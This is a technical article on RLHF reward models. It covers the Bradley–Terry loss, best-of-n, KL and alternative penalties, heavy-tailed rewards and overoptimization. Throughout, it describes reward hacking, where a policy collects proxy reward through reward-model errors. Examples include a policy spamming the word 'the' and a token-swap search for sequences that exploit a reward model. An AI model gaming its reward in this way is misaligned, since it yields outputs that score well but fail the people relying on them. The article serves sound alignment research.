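# How the choice of loss function shapes reward model behavior at the extremes

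## How reward models are trained and then optimized against

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers need one because much of what people want from a response can't be written as a formula. But people can judge which of two responses is better, and a network can learn to predict those judgments. The developer then adjusts a language model so that its responses score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and optimize the language model against that reward model.

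Training the reward model means minimizing a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong each prediction is. The choice of loss affects how far apart the model's scores are, and the third step concentrates on the highest scores.

### Preference pairs and the log loss

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 annotated comparisons. Two different language models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Three to five annotators independently rated which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team averaged and rounded the three ratings that agreed most, but dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. It did not train on comparisons that came out as ties.

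Getting from such judgments to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Since networks output numbers of either sign, it is convenient to write the strength as p = e^r, where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

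P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = r_i − r_j.

The reward gap z is the reward of the chosen response i minus the reward of the rejected response j. A link function converts this gap into the probability that i is preferred to j. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function, σ(z), which gives a probability of 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 99.3% for a gap of 5.

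The loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(z) over all the pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and flipping the sign turns maximizing into minimizing. Each pair then contributes

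−ln σ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, or log loss for short. Lambert, in the chapter *Reward Modeling*, points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging, because maximizing the average probability of the labels is a different objective. (It amounts to minimizing 1 − σ(z), which can never charge more than 1 for any pair, whereas the log loss has no upper limit.)

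The log loss is ln 2, about 0.693, when the two responses have equal scores. It falls to 0.127 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.127 when it scores 2 points lower. As the preferred response's lead grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so minimizing the loss still favors a wider gap even when the pair is correctly ordered.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 3 and 1 produce the same loss as rewards of 103 and 101. The constant added to both rewards can differ from one prompt to the next, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and *OR Else* (2026) describes it as "not identified" in a small reward model trained this way. A score of 6 on one prompt and 4 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better. The link function does fix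 the unit of the scale, so a gap of 1 always means predicted odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

### Two ways to use the reward

The simpler method is best-of-n, which doesn't change the language model's weights. The developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing n optimizes more strongly for reward.

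To compare best-of-n with other methods, researchers measure how far each method moves the distribution of responses from that of the reference model, which is the language model before optimization. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its probability under the reference model, then average over responses from the new distribution. For best-of-n, the divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. The number of samples needed therefore grows roughly exponentially with the divergence.

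Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The language model in training, known as the policy, produces responses, receives their rewards and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. Developers usually subtract a charge for drifting from the reference model, the KL penalty, so that for each prompt the policy π maximizes

average of r under π − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model and β sets the price of moving away from it.

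This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and dividing by the total Z, so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective and rearranging leaves β ln Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z, so the arbitrary zero point of the rewards does not affect π*.

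A prompt might have three possible responses. A is an ordinary answer, B is a better one, and C is an odd one that the reference model almost never produces but that the reward model happens to score very highly.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 53.8% | 0.3% |
| B | 1 | 29% | 36.8% | 1.0% |
| C | 5 | 1% | 9.4% | 98.7% |

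At β = 2 the multiplier for C is e^2.5, about 12, which raises its probability from 1% to just over 9%. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is e^10, about 22,000, and C gets almost all of the probability. Best-of-n can also select C. A batch of 100 samples contains C at least once 63% of the time, and best-of-n then selects it because it has the highest reward.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Suppose that C is no better than A, so that the true rewards, which measure the quality people want, are 0, 1 and 0. The learned score is only a proxy reward for that quality. With no optimization, the average proxy reward is 0.34 and the average true reward is 0.29. At β = 2, they rise to 0.84 and 0.37. At β = 0.5, the average proxy reward rises to 4.95, but the average true reward falls to 0.01.

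C is an example of reward hacking, in which the policy collects proxy reward through an error in the reward model without a matching gain in quality. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* gives the examples of long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that the reward model happens to score well. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can earn high reward on prompts it has never seen, but that reward no longer reflects what people wanted.

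Measuring this with people is expensive, since someone would have to judge new responses at every stage of every run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of human judges. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no disagreement. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score throughout.

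Gold scores rose and then fell, while proxy scores went on rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each setting, the gold reward followed

- best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d).

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b). The reinforcement learning curve bends over more slowly and peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Both formulas were chosen by trying out alternatives, so the fit alone would be weak evidence. But the best-of-n formula was settled using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

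The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies gave better gold scores. More data also improved gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done, but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend heavily on their training settings.

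They also asked what kind of error could make the gold reward fall. If the gold reward were normally distributed and the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy would partly favor noise, but the gold reward would never fall. It did fall, so the errors must have a different distribution or a different relation to the gold reward. The experiment varied model size, data and optimizer but did not compare training losses, so it does not show how much of the fall a different loss would have prevented.

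Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The curve fitted well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, all trained on the log loss. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy under best-of-n. This peak rose linearly with the square root of ln M, which grows only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxies a plain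 logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that extra comparisons help less and less.

### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

The log loss remains the default for reward models that output a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it as part of the standard recipe. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used only the log loss to train eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million curated pairs. The largest beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks, which they credit to the data. They also found that, among older models built on Gemma-2-27B, versions with modified losses scored below the original on average, a finding they limit to that series. Wang and colleagues instead trained with a scaled version of the log loss that also uses the annotators' strength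 ratings.

More significantly, several developers have stopped using scalar reward models of this kind in their main training runs. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the program can supply the reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which covers one of NVIDIA's open models, describes reinforcement learning from such verifiable rewards as the primary stage and RLHF as a separate stage near the end.

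For tasks that no program can check, the replacement is often a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving a score or verdict. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that these were somewhat more accurate than their scalar models (84.2% against 82.4% on one benchmark) but needed over 100 times the computation per judgment, which they thought made them much less practical for RLHF. NVIDIA still adopted them for RLHF because, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), they generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative model compares every pair of sampled responses to a prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes comparing each response with a fixed one from another company's model and averaging scores over the items of a rubric, a list of criteria for a good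 answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models altogether, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and used rule-based checks and test cases for easily verified tasks and a generative model with rubrics for the rest.

A rubric reward usually has a fixed maximum. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, a language model grades each criterion from 0 to 4, and the reward is the weighted average of these grades after they are rescaled to between 0 and 1. No response can therefore score above 1, whereas the log loss sets no such limit on a scalar reward.

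Overoptimization also occurs with generative reward models, at least in one test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of generative judges and rated the results with a separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge. With one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. The judges only chose the better of two stories, so an oversized reward score cannot have caused the decline. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed test pairs, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained on judges that answered directly reached higher peak gold ratings. The gold judge was itself a learned model that agreed with votes on Reddit stories 79% of the time, so its ratings are not a direct measure of human opinion.

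## Why the highest rewards decide what the optimized model does

Under a KL penalty, optimization weights each response's original probability by e^(r/β), which is how the odd response C could take almost all of the probability. A real language model has far more than three possible responses, and the outcome depends on how quickly responses become rare as their rewards rise. If they become rare fast enough to offset the exponential, the highest rewards have limited influence. Otherwise, the responses with the highest rewards can dominate the average reward, however rare they were at the start.

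### Heavy and light tails

Let P(R > t) be the chance that a response sampled from the reference model gets a reward above t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call the distribution of R heavy-tailed if

e^(ct) · P(R > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every c > 0.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In a light-tailed distribution, it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. Normal distributions, exponential distributions, and any distribution with a maximum value have light tails. Tails that shrink like 1/t² or e^(−√t) are heavy.

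A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

The definition matters because it determines when the normalizing total Z, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference model, is finite. Z is finite for every β if rewards are normally distributed, but only for β above 1 if they have an exponential tail e^(−t). If the tail is heavy, Z is infinite for every β, and no optimal policy exists because, for any policy, another achieves a higher penalized reward.

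### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They first prove that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, we can find another distribution with as high a mean as we choose and as small a KL divergence from the reference as we choose.

If the reward has a heavy tail, we can construct a model whose mean reward is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the original model is close to zero. We pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, scaling up the probabilities of all outputs with rewards above t by the same factor and scaling down the rest. Rewards above t average more than t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(R > t)), where P is the probability under the original model. With a heavy tail,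 ln(1/P(R > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows, however large we make c.

Take c = 1 and compare a tail of 1/t² (for t above 1) with an exponential tail e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | 1/t² tail: gain in mean | 1/t² tail: KL cost | e^(−t) tail: gain in mean | e^(−t) tail: KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.64 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
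| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.0059 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 0.000013 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand under the 1/t² tail adds about 2 to the mean and takes about 0.006 nats of KL divergence. Under the exponential tail, the starting chance is e^(−1000), so reaching one in a thousand takes about 1 nat and adds only 1 to the mean. At higher thresholds, the same gains take almost no KL divergence under the 1/t² tail but still take about 1 nat under the exponential tail.

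Kwa and colleagues' second theorem shows that if the true reward is light-tailed, its mean returns to the reference level as the KL divergence goes to zero. If the true reward V is standard normal, a divergence of d nats can change its mean by at most √(2d), which is 0.11 in the second row and 0.005 in the third, while the proxy reward has risen by 2 in both. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization leaves the true reward where it started. The problem would also be hard to detect by reading samples, since 999 responses in 1,000 would be much as before.

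A third theorem extends the result to language models, which pick one token at a time. Each choice just appends a token, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a suitable policy can produce any distribution over finished texts. None of the three theorems assumes that the error is independent of the true reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, and the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence near a target, as some RLHF systems do. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Once exploited errors supply most of the proxy reward, lowering the quality of ordinary responses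 to allow larger errors reduces that reward very little.

They also produced the effect on purpose. They treated a reward model based on Pythia 1B, a small open language model, as the true reward, then added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response contained the word "the". Midway through reinforcement learning with a KL target of 0.5, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later it wrote little else, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The error was artificial, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this result.

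### Light-tailed error and the independence assumption

For light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove a much more encouraging result. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no maximum, then the true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The reason is that e^((V+X)/β) factors into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). When X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average whatever the value of V. The policy therefore ends up with the same distribution of true reward as if it had optimized V directly with the same β. The error wastes some KL divergence but does no other harm. (The argument needs Z to be finite for every β. Normal tails satisfy this but exponential ones do not, so the theorem as stated covers slightly too much.)

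Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a simpler model, closer to best-of-n, that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the independent error has a tail lighter than any exponential, the average true reward of the surviving responses goes to infinity. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to its starting value. This is because, with heavy tails, a very large sum usually comes from one very large term, which here is the error.

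Simulations with n up to 65,536 were consistent with this. The true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, except when the error followed a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. With normal errors, the true reward rose over the whole range of n. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it began to decline at around n = 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and peaked near the end of the range in the sixth. With Lévy errors, optimization never helped noticeably.

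The favorable case depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality and perfectly accurate for the best responses. But a very high proxy reward now almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large error, because the best responses have no error to raise their proxy reward. Among responses with a proxy reward above 10, the average true reward is about 0.6, compared with 2.1 if the error had standard deviation 2 for every response. As the threshold rises, this average levels off at 1, not at 0 as the paper states, because the selected responses concentrate near the top of the range from −1 to 1.

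Dependence between the error and the true reward doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers a true reward and an error that are jointly normal and possibly correlated. If the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated, the expected true reward goes to infinity as selection gets stronger, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected responses goes to zero. With jointly normal variables, the average true reward is a straight-line function of the proxy, so it can't rise and then fall. Light-tailed errors can produce a rise and fall only if their relation to quality changes as the proxy increases.

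El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which excessive optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs in their setting.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used two kinds of input. One was 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The other was 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 2 7B-chat wrote and Starling scored. (For the random sequences, the main text lists Pythia and Llama 7B-chat as the scorers, but the plots name Starling in place of Llama.)

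One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which averages how far the logarithms of the largest observations exceed the logarithm of a cutoff. If the tail is a power law 1/t^a, the estimate settles near 1/a as the cutoff varies.

| Reward model | Input | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | random tokens | roughly normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Llama responses | roughly normal, skewed to the left; Hill estimate never settles |
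| Starling 7B-alpha | random tokens | ambiguous; heavier than normal, Hill estimate about 0.20 but fluctuating |

An estimate of 0.20 would correspond to a tail of about 1/t⁵. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama responses than to the random tokens because a chat model is a much more realistic reference model.

Samples of this size contain almost no information about events rarer than one in 30,000, where the policies in the theorem would operate. The paper therefore also reports a direct search for high-scoring sequences, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence found, 133 tokens long, scored 2.2377 on Starling, and Llama would produce it with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats, as much as best-of-n does with about 1.7 million samples. The paper puts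 the resulting gain at 0.02571, but its printed inputs, 1% of (2.2377 − 0.3329), give 0.01905. A base reward of −0.3329 would produce the printed result, so a minus sign is probably missing. Either way, the gain is tiny for such a large divergence.

I take this as decent evidence against extreme tails in these two models, and weak evidence about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the error could be heavy-tailed even if the proxy is light-tailed, since heavy tails in V and X could cancel. Kwa and colleagues also did not vary the training loss, so they could not isolate its effect on the tail.

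If tails are light, something else must explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and quality, because the features that produce large errors may also make responses worse. They leave open the possibility that a better search would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models differed from the open ones. But overoptimization can happen without a heavy tail. In the three-response example, no reward was above 5, and the true reward still collapsed because the largest error was on a poor response.

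### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem under assumptions that rule out heavy tails. For each prompt, the true rewards of the reference model's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a response's true reward is also its quality percentile. The proxy reward is a function f of the true reward and has the same uniform distribution. The reward model can therefore rank responses incorrectly, but it can't change the overall distribution of rewards.

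Two results follow. The KL divergence of the optimal policy depends only on β, because every such proxy has the same distribution of scores. The average true reward is

∫ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)], with u running from 0 to 1,

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the response with proxy reward u. The exponential weight makes mistakes at the top matter far more. At β = 0.1, the 10% of responses with the highest proxy rewards receive 63% of the policy's probability, and the lowest 10% receive less than 0.01%.

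Zhang and colleagues compare a correct proxy with ones that reverse the order of the best or worst responses. The table applies their formula to a proxy that reverses the bottom half and to one that reverses the top half. The last column adds a different mistake, where the proxy ranks the worst 1% of responses above all the others but otherwise keeps the correct order.

| β | KL (nats) | Correct order | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed | Worst 1% placed on top |
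|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.657 | 0.634 | 0.597 | 0.644 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.632 | 0.768 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.595 | 0.815 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.520 | 0.597 |
| 0.005 | 4.30 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.505 | 0.140 |

The reference model averages 0.5. Reversing the bottom half soon makes no difference, while reversing the top half makes the true reward rise and then fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from inaccuracy among high-reward responses, and that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training.

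As the last column shows, moving a few terrible responses to the top does far more damage than reversing the top 10%. With those few responses moved, the proxy still orders about 98% of all pairs correctly. Reversing the top 10% would never reduce the true reward below 0.9 under strong optimization, because the policy would still be choosing among the best tenth. So a reward model has to keep bad responses out of the top as well as distinguish excellent responses from very good ones. Overall accuracy on preference pairs does not measure either ability very well.

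Their experiments used rubrics written by GPT-4.1. They compared the rubric scores with a judge's preferences on response pairs from a stronger model and pairs from a weaker one. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 40.3% of the stronger model's pairs and 66.2% of the weaker model's. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% is not necessarily worse than chance. After the team refined the rubrics using four pairs of very good responses, agreement rose to 49.2% and 68.9%. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.7% to 31.4%, and overoptimization set in later with iteratively refined rubrics.

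This fits the theory, though some questions remain. Using a more diverse set of very good responses raised the win rate further, to 34.4%, although agreement on the stronger model's pairs fell to 47.9%. GPT-4.1 was also deliberately used as the final judge, which removes disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge but leaves open how far people would agree.

### Penalties for heavier tails

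Another response is to keep the reward model and change the penalty. Under the KL penalty, making a rare response 1,000 times as likely adds only ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the charge each time the policy produces it. The chi-squared divergence, written χ², charges for the probability ratio π/π₀ itself:

χ² = average of (π/π₀ − 1) under π.

For the 1/t² tail, the earlier move at t = 1,000 has a χ² of about 1 and a KL divergence of only 0.0059. At t = 1,000,000, the χ² is still about 1. If the proxy reward has a finite standard deviation under the reference model, its average can rise by at most √χ² of those standard deviations. Many heavy tails, including 1/t³, have a finite standard deviation, but 1/t² is the borderline case and its standard deviation is infinite.

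Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ above zero under the reference model. Then, measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference model,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

With ρ = 0.6 and χ² = 4, the proxy gain can't exceed 2, and the subtracted term is 1.6. A proxy gain of 1.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A proxy gain of 1.5 does not guarantee any improvement, because the bound is then negative. The result does not assume independence or light tails, but using it requires knowing or estimating the correlation.

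In the RLHF test, which used a larger reward model as the gold model, the reference policy scored 16.37. Optimizing without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16, while optimizing with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Almost all the benefit came from having some penalty, and the 0.13 difference between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 across random seeds.

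*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a χ² penalty to a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can make a response at most 1 + R/β times as likely as it was before training, up to a constant factor. Under the KL penalty, a response can become up to about e^(R/β) times as likely.

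In the three-response example, using half of χ² as the penalty (their convention) with β = 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 22%, 67% and 10%, for an average true reward of 0.67. The KL penalty at β = 2 gave C a similar probability, 9%, but B only 37%. So the χ² penalty shifts much more probability to the good response, B, for about the same probability of the faulty one, C. It doesn't correct the reward model, though, and at β = 0.05 the probability of C rises to 81%.

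Huang and colleagues also prove that the number of preference pairs needed to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For standard methods, that number can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof assumes bounded rewards, so it addresses errors from missing data rather than heavy tails.

Heavy tails are the explicit subject of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, who use the Rényi divergence of order α:

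D_α = ln(average of (π/π₀)^α under π₀) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence D_α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. With a limit on D_α, the optimal policy gives zero probability to responses below some reward threshold s, and weights the others by (r − s)^(1/(α−1)) instead of e^(r/β). The proxy reward can then provably rise only by a finite amount if P(|R| > t) is at most 2e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition allows heavy tails such as e^(−√t), but not power laws such as 1/t². The result bounds the increase in the proxy reward but doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

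One of their experiments bears on how much the size of the top rewards matters. They raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This greatly stretches the extremes but preserves the order of the responses, so the reward model's accuracy on preference pairs doesn't change. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but generally rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The same contrast appeared with unaltered rewards when they trained a policy to find token sequences that exploit a reward model.

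Part of the improvement may simply come from a stronger penalty. The experiments kept β at 1 for every order α, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, so the higher orders penalized the same change in the policy at least as much as KL did.

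## Which errors each loss punishes and which it tolerates

Changing the penalty affects how far the policy follows a faulty reward, but it does not correct the fault. Which faults remain after training depends partly on the loss. The slope of the loss at a pair's reward gap z determines how strongly that pair affects each training step. Training widens the gap quickly where the slope is steep and negative, and barely changes it where the slope is near zero.

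### Five losses as functions of the reward gap

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward modeling as classification, where the task is to predict which of two responses people chose. Any loss for two-way classification can then take z as its input. The tables compare the log loss with four alternatives. The hinge and squared losses need a target gap, which is 1 here.

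| Loss | Formula | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 5 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 5.007 | 0.693 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 148.4 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | 36 | 1 | 16 | 81 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |

| Loss | Slope | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 5 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
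| Log | −1/(1 + e^z) | −0.993 | −0.5 | −0.0067 | −0.00005 |
| Exponential | −e^(−z) | −148.4 | −1 | −0.0067 | −0.00005 |
| Hinge | −1 below z = 1, 0 above | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | 2(z − 1) | −12 | −2 | 8 | 18 |
| Sigmoid | −e^z/(1 + e^z)² | −0.0066 | −0.25 | −0.0066 | −0.00005 |

The losses differ most on a badly misordered pair, at z = −5. The exponential loss gives such a pair a gradient about 150 times as large as the log loss does, so a few of these pairs can dominate training. Under the log and hinge losses, the gradient stays at about 1 however badly the pair is misordered. The sigmoid loss gives it almost no gradient, which limits the damage from a wrong label but also does little to correct a real error by the model. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) finds the same ordering in guarantees on classification error when scores are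 bounded by B. The guarantee depends on the square of B for the squared loss and exponentially on B for the exponential loss, while the log loss behaves much like the hinge.

When two responses have nearly equal scores, all five losses push up the score of the response labeled as better relative to the other. Tang and colleagues require every loss in their family to have a negative slope at zero.

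The log, exponential and sigmoid losses are almost identical for a pair that is already well ordered, because all three shrink like e^(−z). Replacing one with another changes how training treats misordered pairs but has almost no direct effect on well-ordered ones. The hinge loss is flat beyond its target, so a gap of 100 gives the same loss as a gap of 2. Only the squared loss penalizes a gap for being too wide. Its value is 81 at z = 10, more than twice its value at z = −5, where the pair is in the wrong order.

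Adding a margin moves the flat region but doesn't remove it. *APLOT* (2025) analyzes a log loss that replaces the gap z with z − μ. Setting μ = 5 changes the slope at a gap of 5 from −0.0067 to −0.5, but the slope at a gap of 10 is still only −0.0067.

Some researchers choose a loss by how closely it approximates the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a misordered pair and 0 for a correctly ordered one. *RePO* (2025) proves that a hinge-type loss is the convex envelope of the 0–1 loss, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it, and that the log loss is not. This property is good for ranking pairs correctly, but it doesn't help with the size of the top rewards, because the 0–1 loss is 0 for every correctly ordered pair, however far apart the two rewards are.

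The size of each update also depends on the responses' features. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features that the network computes for a response, the update to those weights is the slope times the difference between the two responses' features. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that two pairs with the same prediction error can therefore get very different updates. When the two responses have similar features, the update is small. An excellent response and a very good one probably have similar features more often than an excellent response and a terrible one, so this may weaken training on the distinctions that matter at the top.

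### Small differences in loss, large differences in the policy

Tang and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to show that

z/β = change in the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one,

where the change is relative to the reference model. Widening a gap from 5 to 10 lowers the log loss by only 0.0067. At β = 1, it also multiplies the policy's odds by e^5, or about 148.

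A five-point change multiplies the odds by 148 anywhere on the scale but matters far more at the top. Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in 10,000 samples, and every other response has a reward z points lower.

| Gap z | Log loss when the label favors this response | Policy's probability of writing it at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.00007% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.01% |
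| 5 | 0.0067 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 69% |

The loss is flattest at high margins, where the optimizer is most sensitive. Raising a response's margin from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.01, but the response goes from rare to most of the policy's output. An increase from −5 to 0 barely affects the policy, even though it lowers the loss by more than 4.

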